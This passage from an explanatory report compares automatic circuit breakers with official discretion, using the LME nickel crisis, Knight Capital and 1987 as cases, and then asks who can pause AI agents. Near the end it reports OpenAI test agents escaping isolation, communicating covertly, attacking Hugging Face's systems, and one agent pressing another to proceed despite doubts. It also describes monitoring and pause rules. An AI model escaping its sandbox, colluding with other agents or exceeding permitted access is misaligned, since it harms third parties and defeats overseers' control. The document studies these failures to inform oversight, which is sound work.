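The judges asked whether a reasonable exchange could have made the same choice, not whether they would have made it themselves, and gave weight to the managers' expertise and the urgency of the situation. Chamberlain had decided in about 20 minutes that the market was disorderly, whereas the consultancy's review of the causes took months. He did not know about the short squeeze or that his own staff had switched off the price bands. The courts held that he did not need to know the cause, as long as he could reasonably conclude that nothing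 in the market for physical nickel explained the price.

One part of the managers' case for urgency was weaker than they had assumed. Males observed that the "death spiral" could not begin until the market reopened, because the clearing house could not buy nickel to close a defaulter's position while the market was shut. He still accepted that the decision was urgent, because members who might default could keep trading in other metals and the clearing house remained exposed.

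#### Where the two courts differed

The High Court had stressed that Elliott and Jane Street were sophisticated firms that chose to trade under the LME's rules, and it gave the exchange wide discretion over whether to consult them. The Court of Appeal reached the same result but disagreed with this reasoning. It held that traders who accept an exchange's power to cancel trades do not give up the ordinary protections of public law, and that judges must decide for themselves whether a procedure was fair.

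The two courts also disagreed about whether Elliott had property rights. The High Court held that it had none, because the exchange had not finished processing Elliott's trades. According to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, the Court of Appeal found that Elliott did have them, but that they had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel.

The Supreme Court refused Elliott permission to appeal on 29 January 2025. Three other groups of investors then dropped their claims, according to LME's *Judicial review*.

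### A lawful decision and inadequate controls

Two months later the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. It was the regulator's first penalty against a UK exchange. The FCA found that the LME's escalation process, overnight arrangements and use of the price bands were inadequate, and said the exchange "should have been better prepared" (FCA, 2025).

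This is consistent with the courts' rulings because the courts considered a different question. They examined the choice Chamberlain faced on Tuesday morning, when every option was bad, while the FCA examined the LME's controls since January 2018 and why the exchange had been so poorly placed to respond. Cancelling the trades could be a reasonable response even if better staffing might have made the situation less severe.

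The High Court and the FCA disagreed about one fact, the effect of switching off the price bands. The High Court, relying mainly on evidence from the LME's chief operating officer, found that it had "no real causative effect", since traders could telephone to confirm that an order was genuine and have it accepted anyway. The FCA found that without the bands the price rose much faster than it otherwise could have. The LME has since accepted that some of its systems and controls contributed to the speed of the rise, according to Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a Recognised Investment Exchange*.

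The FCA's account is more convincing because the regulator investigated how staff had operated the bands. At its widest setting, the static band limited price moves to about $6,000 an hour. If the team had left it alone at 4:49, the price at 6:08 would have been roughly $68,000 instead of $101,365.

That might not have prevented the crisis. If margin calls rose in line with the price, members would still have owed about $12 billion at $68,000, far more than Monday's record. The FCA identified the private positions as the largest cause of the volatility. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) explains that the regulator did not have to decide whether the bands would have been sufficient if they had worked as intended. Working bands would at least have given managers more time to call a halt.

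The LME also made the episode harder to review. Senior managers learned around 9 March that staff had switched off the bands, but the exchange did not tell the FCA until 19 May, six weeks after the regulator asked about them. The exchange had not kept a reliable record of the band settings and had to reconstruct one. The FCA did not think the LME had meant to mislead it, but treated the delay as a reason for a larger fine.

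### Reopening with limits

Nickel trading resumed at 8 a.m. on 16 March, eight days after the halt. By then Tsingshan's banks had agreed to support the company, which reduced the risk that it would have to buy nickel however high the price. While the market was closed, the clearing house kept using Monday's closing price to calculate margin, and members paid without defaulting.

The LME also introduced daily price limits for all its main metals. The FCA gives the nickel limit as 15% above or below the previous day's close. If this limit had applied on 7 March, it would have stopped the rise at about $33,300, before most of London was at work. It would also have blocked any part of the rise that reflected a real threat to supply, which was the committee's objection at the time.

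The exchange did not reopen nickel for overnight trading until March 2023, a year after the crisis. It now requires weekly reports of large private positions, and its 2023 action plan included closer real-time monitoring and a better method for setting the daily limits. The FCA has also changed its rules to address the risks that private positions create for exchanges.

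## Choosing between a human decision and an automatic trigger

The LME's managers took almost two and a half hours to halt nickel trading in March 2022, and the exchange then adopted automatic price limits. China's securities regulator did the opposite in January 2016, withdrawing its new automatic halts on their fourth trading day. A trigger acts faster than any official and follows a rule that traders know in advance, but an official can ask why the price is moving. The value of each advantage depends on the emergency and on what traders do when they see a halt coming.

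### Speed

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Much of the early selling was in E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 that trade on the Chicago exchange CME. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the official investigation, reports that one fund manager's computer program sold about 35,000 of these contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In that time long-term sellers as a group sold about 80,000 and long-term buyers bought only 50,000, so short-term traders had to buy the rest.

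At 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told the Senate that sales of just 1,100 contracts accompanied the drop. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally a quarter of a point, briefly reached 6.5 points. CME's software then paused trading for five seconds. The pause is meant to interrupt a chain reaction in which a falling price triggers traders' standing sell orders, which push the price down further and trigger more orders. No official could have noticed the fall, let alone considered a halt, before the software acted.

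CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, because it let traders enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own software, but the sequence of events supports its claim. Selling eased and buying picked up after the pause, and the futures price started to rise before the price of the main fund that tracks the index. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery was not caused by the program stopping. Nobody can know whether buyers would have returned without the pause.

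The pause applied only to futures. Stock exchanges kept trading, and a second shortage of buyers was developing in individual stocks at about the same time. This is why CME later asked regulators to abolish placeholder quotes, which could let a valuable share trade for a penny.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no effective automatic stop when its software failed on 1 August 2012. SEC (2013) traces the fault to 2005, when Knight moved a section of code and broke an unused function in the program that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and when the market opened on 1 August some orders set off the old function. The program no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares and eventually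 lost more than $460 million.

The program kept trading while Knight's technology staff looked for the fault, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The firm had a tool to monitor its financial risk but had not connected it to the program, so exceeding a capital limit did not stop the orders. The SEC also found that Knight lacked a basic control to compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The program sent out 4 million orders for the 212 it received, so that control would have caught the problem almost at once.

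Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts. But people can't respond even to a proper alert until they read it, and the LME's overnight staff in Hong Kong emailed mailboxes that nobody was watching.

A fast automatic pause may not give people enough time to respond. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee reviewing the crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news. Trading programs can reset their prices in five seconds, but a person needs longer to read an announcement. Some emergencies leave officials time to think. In September 2001, the stock exchanges had 44 minutes between the first attack and the scheduled opening, then almost a week to plan the restart.

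### Predictability

In October 1987 the United States had no market-wide circuit breaker, so traders had to guess whether officials would halt trading. On Monday 19 October the Dow fell 22.6%. David Ruder, the SEC's chairman, told reporters that day that a halt was possible. According to Financial History (2018), shortly after 1 p.m. a newswire reported his comments about a "very temporary" halt, and the Dow fell 112 points in the next hour. The SEC quickly denied that it had discussed a closure.

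The report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady report after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, also places the last 100 points of the early afternoon decline after reports of a closure began to circulate. One reason for this drop was that arbitrageurs stopped buying futures. When futures became cheap, they normally bought them and sold the matching stocks in New York, but if the NYSE closed between the two trades, they would own futures in a falling market with nothing to offset them. Without their buying, futures prices fell further below stock prices.

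Automatic selling also pushed prices down that day, as well as the rumour. Large institutions were following "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling automatically as prices fall, and between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m. they sold about $1.3 billion in futures and $900 million in stocks. The Dow would probably have fallen that afternoon whatever Ruder had said.

The confusion was worse on Tuesday. This table combines the Brady report with *Testimony Prepared for the Record*, the congressional testimony of Chicago Board Options Exchange president Henry (1987).

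| New York time, 20 October 1987 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | The price of S&P 500 futures begins a fall of 27% |
| About 11:50 a.m. | The options exchange halts its main index options |
| 12:15 p.m. | CME halts S&P 500 futures, partly because of a rumour that the NYSE is about to close |
| About 12:30 p.m. | The SEC tells the options exchange that the NYSE will close within minutes |
| Just after 1 p.m. | Futures trading resumes; the NYSE has not closed |

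The SEC later called the options exchange again to say there would be no closure. An SEC official confirmed this account in the Los Angeles Times' *Received Call From SEC Warning That Halt Was Minutes Away*. Richard Grasso, then an executive vice president of the NYSE, denied that his exchange had been minutes from closing and said a halt was only one option. CME had therefore halted a major market partly in response to a decision to close that the NYSE never made.

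The mistake did no obvious harm to stocks, and may have helped them for a while. The Dow rose 125 points in the 45 minutes after the futures halt began, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened. The task force reasoned that the halt had cut most portfolio insurers off from the market and removed a frighteningly low futures price from traders' screens. But some options customers had paid panic prices that morning for protection against a further fall, and they lost heavily when they sold it in the afternoon.

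The Brady report argued that markets can absorb only so much selling at once, so trading will stop in a severe crash whether or not anyone has planned for it. In October 1987 order systems jammed, telephones went unanswered and exchanges halted trading one by one. The report recommended planned halts over "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It said exchanges should coordinate these halts across stocks, futures and options, and write them into the rules before a crisis. Traders could use the pause to check who was solvent and look for buyers. Large investors would also know in advance that they might be unable to sell everything at once, and might choose less dangerous strategies.

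A written rule is less predictable when the facts it depends on are uncertain, because officials must then use the judgment it was supposed to replace. In 1987, the options exchange had a rule that required it to halt index options when stocks making up more than 20% of the index had stopped trading. But Henry testified that information about which stocks were trading was "fragmentary and uncertain". His officials halted the options because they believed that the market had passed the 20% mark.

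### Information

Subrahmanyam made the main theoretical case for discretion in *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (1995) and restated it in his review for the UK government. He argues that investors who cannot watch the market all day may need protection when it becomes illiquid, meaning that even small orders move the price a long way. A large fall in price may be a sign of illiquidity, but it may also mean that the asset is worth less than people thought, in which case a halt only delays an accurate price. An automatic trigger responds to both cases in the same way because it measures only the size of the fall. An official can also look at the news, the orders waiting and the gap between buying and selling prices.

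Suppose the market falls past a trigger 20 times over many years. Bad news justifies the fall in 15 cases, and buyers have disappeared for no good reason in the other five. Suppose also that officials correctly identify four out of five cases of each kind.

| | Useful halts | Needless halts | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Officials | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The officials avoid 12 needless halts but miss one of the five emergencies. They do better than the automatic trigger only if missing that emergency and taking time to decide in the other four do less harm than the 12 needless halts would have done.

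Officials can also respond to problems that don't show up in prices. No price limit would have caught the failed data feed behind Nasdaq's three-hour halt in August 2013, since the danger was that investors could not see prices. An exchange could write a trigger that monitors the feed, but it would have to foresee the failure and know whether a halt was the right response. The NYSE did better in 2014 by trading through a similar failure.

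Officials' extra information may be wrong, which weakens Subrahmanyam's argument. In 1987 the SEC relayed a false warning about the NYSE. In 2022 the LME's chief executive did not know that his own staff had switched off the nickel price bands.

Spain is a rare market where both methods can be compared. *Trading Halts or Price Limits* (Kim, Yagüe and Yang, 2003) covers stocks there from 1998 to 2001. The Spanish regulator could suspend a stock at its discretion, and an automatic limit stopped most stocks from trading more than 15% above or below the previous close. After a suspension, volatility stayed about the same and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. After a stock hit its limit, volatility rose, and the gap widened if it was the lower limit.

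These results favour discretion, but the suspended companies were larger and traded more actively than the ones that hit a limit. The regulator also usually announced a reason for a suspension, whereas many stocks hit a limit for no clear reason. News that explains a price move may have calmed traders more than the suspension did. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Don Coursey and Edward Dyl, which Kim and colleagues describe, prices instead adjusted to news fastest with no restrictions, more slowly with price limits and most slowly with halts. But all the traders in that experiment had the same information, so a halt could not help spread it.

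### The magnet effect

If traders know that a 7% fall will stop the market, some will try to sell at 6%. Their selling can cause the halt they feared. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) uses a mathematical model to show how traders who bring their orders forward can make prices more volatile.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain the effect through borrowing. In their model, two kinds of investor disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because an optimist can sell some shares whenever the price drops. During a halt, the optimist cannot sell and might be unable to repay the loan. Optimists therefore repay their loans before the halt by selling shares to pessimists, who will buy only at a price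 they consider fair.

In a simplified example, optimists think a share is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $90. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average weighted by each group's wealth. If each group owns half the wealth, the price is about $95, and the approach of a halt pushes it down to $90. If pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth, the price starts at about $99 and can fall $9 instead of $5. The price therefore falls further when optimists hold more of the wealth, which surprised the researchers.

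In the model, adding a circuit breaker makes the price more likely to reach the trigger level within a given time. This effect is tiny when the price is far from the trigger and grows as the price gets closer. A regulator who sets a threshold by counting large falls in the years before the rule existed will therefore expect too few halts. The breaker also has a benefit in the model, which is that the very largest daily price swings become less common.

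Chen and colleagues deliberately left out panic, poor information and other problems that a halt might cure, so their model measures the harm from a halt but not its full benefits. A halt in their model lasts until the end of the day, which is closer to a 20% Level 3 halt than to a 15-minute pause. Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, found a magnet effect in a different model, in which traders' estimates of the chance of a halt feed back into the price.

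Subrahmanyam thinks discretion weakens the magnet effect, because traders cannot rush to trade before a threshold they do not know. This works only if officials keep quiet about a possible halt. Ruder's remark in 1987 gave traders a reason to hurry even though they did not know when, or whether, a halt would come.

#### Does it happen in real markets?

Chen's team, joined by Hao Xing, later tested the theory on trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market neared a trigger, trading volume rose, volatility rose at an increasing rate, and further falls became more likely. These patterns fit the model, but a market comes close to a 7% fall only on very bad days, when traders would be nervous even without a circuit breaker. The market reached the trigger on only four days during those years, all in March 2020.

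A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of a halt rule from the effect of bad news. Subrahmanyam cites one by Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman in which participants traded faster as the price approached a trigger. He also cites a study of futures markets in October 1989 that found signs of a magnet effect before one price limit and a calming effect before another.

China's experience in 2016 looks like a clear case of the effect. Its rule halted trading for 15 minutes after an index of 300 large stocks fell 5%, and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the market hit both triggers, reaching the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

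The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, traders knew that another small drop would stop them from selling until the next day, which gave them a strong reason to sell at once. But a nearby threshold is also easier to reach by chance, especially in a market as volatile as China's was, so the short interval suggests a magnet effect but doesn't prove one.

The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, the first time its circuit breakers stopped trading. The Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which triggered a 30-minute halt. Trading resumed at 3:06, and 24 minutes later the Dow was down 550 points, which set off the second trigger and closed the market early. Prices stabilised the next day.

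By March 2020 the first two US triggers were six percentage points apart, and the market never reached the second. *Can Circuit Breakers Calm a Market Panic?* (Barhat, 2020) reports that on the first three of the four days with halts, stocks plunged at the opening, which left traders little time to trade faster as the price approached the trigger. Selling continued after the halts, and on 12 March it intensified when trading resumed. The Dow ended that day down 10%.

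Stacey Cunningham, the NYSE's president, said the halts were working as designed by giving investors time to absorb the overnight news. Chen told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the market neared the trigger, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts. Both could be right, but the four halts stopped trading for only an hour in total, which is a small interruption for a precaution, even if it turned out to be unnecessary.

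China set its triggers too tightly and too close together, so their failure is weak evidence against automatic triggers in general. Gould (1988), a US Treasury official, had warned decades earlier that narrow limits that often shut the market would be self-defeating. Chen advises setting wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile, and looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading as well as a fall in price.

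### Pressure

Officials who can halt trading hear from people with money at stake. LME members worried about their margin calls contacted the chief executive on the morning he cancelled the nickel trades. What officials say can also limit their later choices. After Ruder's remark unnerved traders in 1987, the SEC promised to keep the market open, which would have made a later halt harder to justify. Staff may also have leanings they never discuss, which may be one reason US exchanges halted stocks more readily for bad news than for good in the 2012 to 2015 records that Marshall and colleagues studied.

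Traders can still lobby the people who control an automatic trigger. The LME's staff switched off the nickel price bands after traders complained that the system was rejecting their orders. Officials can also write their preferences into the rule itself. The US market-wide circuit breakers, for example, respond only to falling prices. At least that bias is in a public document, where investors can see it and object.

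Traders can also plan around a published rule. Subrahmanyam expects firms to write programs that stop just short of a trigger and send their orders elsewhere. He sees a rarely used discretionary power as a deterrent, since firms that cannot predict a halt have more reason to design their programs carefully. But he accepts that investors may lose trust in a market if they think officials use the power arbitrarily. Small investors, who know the rules least well, may be the most suspicious.

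### How many false alarms is speed worth?

A trigger set to catch every emergency will sometimes stop trading for no good reason. The 1997 halt was probably a false alarm. SEC staff found that the Dow was down only 4.54% when trading stopped, a fall it had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. They also saw little sign that buyers had disappeared. The halt came too early because regulators had set the triggers in points instead of percentages. In 1988, when the Dow was a little above 2,000, the original trigger of 250 points was a fall of about 12%. By 1997 the index had more than tripled, so even a 350-point trigger was a much smaller percentage fall. Regulators later switched to percentages.

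Knight's losses can be used to estimate roughly how many false alarms are worth accepting for a faster halt. The firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. Suppose a trigger would have stopped the program after one minute, with a loss of $10 million, and a person would have stopped it after ten, with a loss of $100 million. The trigger would then have saved $90 million. If each needless halt costs $2 million, an invented figure, the trigger would break even at 45 false alarms for every real event.

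The general formula is:

*false alarms per real event = loss per minute × minutes saved ÷ cost of a false alarm*

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Time a person takes to act | Amount the trigger saves | Break-even at $2 million per false alarm | Break-even at $20 million per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $10 million | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 minutes | $90 million | 45 | 4.5 |
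| 45 minutes | $440 million | 220 | 22 |

The calculation assumes that losses build up evenly. Knight ended the 45 minutes with several billion dollars of unwanted shares, so its final loss also depended on the prices at which it could sell them. The calculation also assumes that the trigger catches every real event. If it catches half, and a person stops the others after ten minutes, the average saving drops to $45 million and the break-even point to about 22 false alarms.

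A third assumption is that people never order a needless halt. If they do, only the trigger's false alarms beyond theirs count against it, which strengthens the case for the trigger. Two omissions weaken that case. The calculation leaves out the magnet effect, which can do harm even on days without a halt, and the possibility that staff may switch the trigger off after many false alarms.

The saving from a stop also depends on whose money counts. Knight's shareholders would have kept the whole $90 million, so the firm had a strong reason to install its own stop. But some of Knight's losses were other traders' gains, so a regulator that cares about the whole market should count a smaller saving.

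The choice of signal may matter more than any of these numbers. Share prices often fall sharply for good reasons, so a price trigger will produce false alarms. A program that sends thousands of times more orders than it receives is almost certainly broken, so a trigger that compares the two counts could act within seconds and would rarely be wrong.

### Letting a trigger start the pause and people decide what follows

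An exchange can use a trigger to stop trading quickly and then let officials decide whether the halt should continue. Spain's stock exchanges did this from November 1999 to May 2001. When a stock hit its 15% limit, the company that ran the trading system could suspend it while officials looked at its volatility, trading volume, number of orders and any important news. They then decided whether to widen the limit. The US rule for single stocks gives officials a smaller role, since the primary listing exchange can only extend the automatic pause by five minutes.

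This approach makes false alarms cheaper. Suppose the $2 million in the Knight example is the cost of a needless half-hour halt, and that the cost is proportional to the halt's length. If an official recognises the mistake and restarts trading after five minutes, the false alarm costs about $333,000. The trigger could then cause up to 270 false alarms per real event and still be worthwhile. The official will sometimes restart a system that is still broken, so the trigger needs to stay active after the restart.

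The first pause should be long enough for the official to learn something. CME's five-second pause suited trading programs that only had to replace their orders, but an official who has to telephone a company or an engineer needs minutes. A longer pause gives traders more reason to sell before it starts, so the pause should last no longer than the review requires. Subrahmanyam also describes a milder first step, in which the exchange collects orders over short intervals and matches them in batches. This slows trading without stopping it, although it may not help if almost everyone wants to sell.

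The rule also has to specify what happens if nobody makes a decision. If trading restarts by default, an absent official cannot trap investors, but a broken system may start up again. A halt that continues by default prevents this, but everyone who needs to sell has to wait until someone lifts it. The better default depends on which mistake is easier to undo. A firm in Knight's position should keep a faulty program off until an engineer approves a restart, because its customers can send their orders through another broker. Shareholders have no such alternative when the whole market stops, so a market-wide pause should end on schedule unless an official gives a reason to extend it.

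## Who can pause AI agents today

Each US stock has a listing exchange, and when that exchange halts trading in the stock, the other exchanges must follow. Nobody has similar authority over AI agents. Several parties can each stop part of what an agent does, usually because they own the computers it uses or have a contract with the person running it. As of December 2026, no US federal law gives an agency a general power to order agents to pause, and the European Union's new powers apply more to models than to agents.

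In the best-documented incidents of 2026, the companies could have stopped their own agents at any time. They lost days or weeks mainly because they either had not noticed the problem or had thought it was minor.

### Who can stop what

Suppose a travel company runs an agent that books hotel rooms. The agent uses a model on the model developer's computers, runs its code on a rented cloud server, pays with a company card and places bookings on a hotel website. The travel company and the businesses that provide these services can each interrupt the agent at a different point.

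| Who | What they can stop | Authority | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person or firm running the agent | The whole agent | Control of the agent and its passwords | Bookings, messages and code the agent has already sent |
| The developer serving the model | The model's replies to one customer or to all of them | Contract, and control of the servers | Agents that use another developer's model or a downloaded copy |
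| A cloud provider | The rented computers | Contract | Copies on other clouds or private machines |
| A payment provider | Purchases | Contract | Anything the agent can do for free |
| The platform the agent acts on | Access to that platform | Ownership and terms of use | The same agent everywhere else |
| A regulator | Whatever its statute covers | Law | Operators abroad, or ones it cannot identify |
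| A court | The conduct of the parties before it | An injunction | Anyone who is not a party |

A developer can quickly disable a model for all its customers or cut off a single one. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its models for every customer on the day it received a government order. In April it had suspended more than 60 accounts at one company, apparently because an automated system made a mistake, according to Tom's Hardware. The company complained that it could appeal only through a web form and got no explanation, whereas even a routine stock halt comes with a code that gives the reason.

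Developers lose this control when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run a copy on their own machines, and only the person running it, or a business the copy depends on, can stop it. This also has benefits. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, tried to analyse the July attack on its systems, commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on the company's own computers. The model's developer could not have switched that copy off during the emergency.

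A platform can block an AI agent regardless of which model the agent uses. For example, an exchange that halts a stock stops AI agents from trading it along with everyone else. But the block only works on that platform. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by cutting network access, and agents in OpenAI's tests then targeted OpenAI's own networks until 19 July. Hugging Face could not ask the operator to stop the agents because it did not know who the operator was. The two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's tests on 20 July.

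Agents sometimes stop themselves, but not reliably. Fortune (2026) reported that in one incident Anthropic disclosed in July, a research model stopped after concluding that the system it had entered was not part of its exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in the OpenAI case, an agent with similar doubts paused, but another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

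### Withdrawing a model or pausing an agent

Most of the legal powers that governments have over AI, or that legislators have proposed, are closer to withdrawing a model than to pausing what its agents are doing. The difference is much like that between delisting a company and halting trading in its stock. Withdrawal affects everyone who uses the model, including people whose agents are behaving well, and may last indefinitely. A pause could stop one firm's agents, or one kind of action, for an hour while someone finds out what is wrong.

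#### The June 2026 order

The US Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to disable its models, an official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The department had not asked for a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying.

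The department relied on export controls, which govern who may receive a technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in their use, and advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Anthropic thought the order might come from a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. If flaws were the concern, nationality was a poor basis for cutting off access, since an American can exploit a flaw as easily as anyone else.

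Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government can also refuse to buy an AI company's products. Fortune (2026) reported that the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026, which limits military agencies' and defence contractors' use of its products. The label followed a dispute over how the military could use Claude, so it had little to do with stopping a faulty agent.

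#### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

These powers give a provider a strong reason to cooperate, but they suit a slow dispute about a product better than an agent that is causing damage now. They also may not cover models that are not on the market. An unreleased research model carried out most of the July attack, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to it. Some lawyers argue more broadly that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of internal testing entirely.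 The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

#### Three US proposals

US rules on the most advanced models have so far focused on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None was law on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), also the source for most of this table.

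| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

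*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, announced the first of these proposals in July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The July version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

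One of these laws might support a short pause, since a suspension could in theory last an hour. But the proposals mainly govern whether a company may develop or release a model. An official would need a narrower power to stop one customer's agents while leaving the model available to everyone else. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start.

#### The courts

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings about the technology from the companies' leaders.

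A win in court would stop far more than a regulator's pause would, but only at those five companies. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes hours, but someone must first discover the harm, identify the company responsible and bring evidence. In July, Hugging Face did not know whom to sue until a week after the intrusion ended.

### How long OpenAI took to stop its agents

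The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

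OpenAI developed the agents, used them itself and owned most of the computers, so it needed nobody's permission to stop the tests. But it missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The times below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| First sign, in 2026 | What staff did | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |
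|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not grasp the significance | 54 days |
| 27 June: a security alert | On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop | 22 days |
| 5 July: an alert after an internal software server fails | Staff take the server offline that day, and hacking tests resume on 7 July | 14 days |
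| 19 July, 12:03 UTC: a security alert | Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The decision on 27 June was probably the most damaging. The alert had worked and staff had traced it to the right test, so they had enough information to justify a pause. Pausing would also have caused little disruption, because no customer depended on the test. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

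The partial stop in early July failed for a different reason. Staff removed one known weakness, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests without understanding how the agents had been using the server. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Before the stock exchanges reopened in 2001, they ran an industry-wide test of the repaired connections. OpenAI would have needed to test whether the agents could still reach the internet, as well as whether the server worked.

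All three security alerts came on a weekend, as did most of the intrusion into Hugging Face. An organisation that pauses agents only when the right people are at work will miss many chances to act, as the LME did overnight.

#### The stop itself took ten days

At 17:34 on 19 July, one agent completed its task, three minutes before staff began to stop the tests. By the next day OpenAI had blocked new launches of the test. By 23 July it had shut down the known work involving that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the family, which it had overlooked.

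Part of the problem was not knowing where everything was running. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and stop tests by type of agent, work or test.

Hugging Face's response was shorter but still took more than two days. Its servers first leaked confidential data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, according to OpenAI's report. The agents' last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several of Hugging Face's security systems had raised alerts, but nobody had connected them or treated them urgently enough. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day.

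#### A new 30-minute rule

OpenAI now aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June staff looked for a reason to stop and did not find one they thought good enough. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to continue, provided the alert had counted as severe.

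An agent can still do a lot in thirty minutes. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July, the busiest day, or about five a minute. At that pace, the agents could take 160 actions before staff were notified, if notification took the full half hour, and another 160 in the thirty minutes while staff decided. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if the people it pages do not respond.

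Anthropic has an automatic trigger that acts sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent the first harmful action if the software recognises it. OpenAI's rule is better suited to activity whose individual steps look harmless.

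### The false police tip and Anthropic's halt

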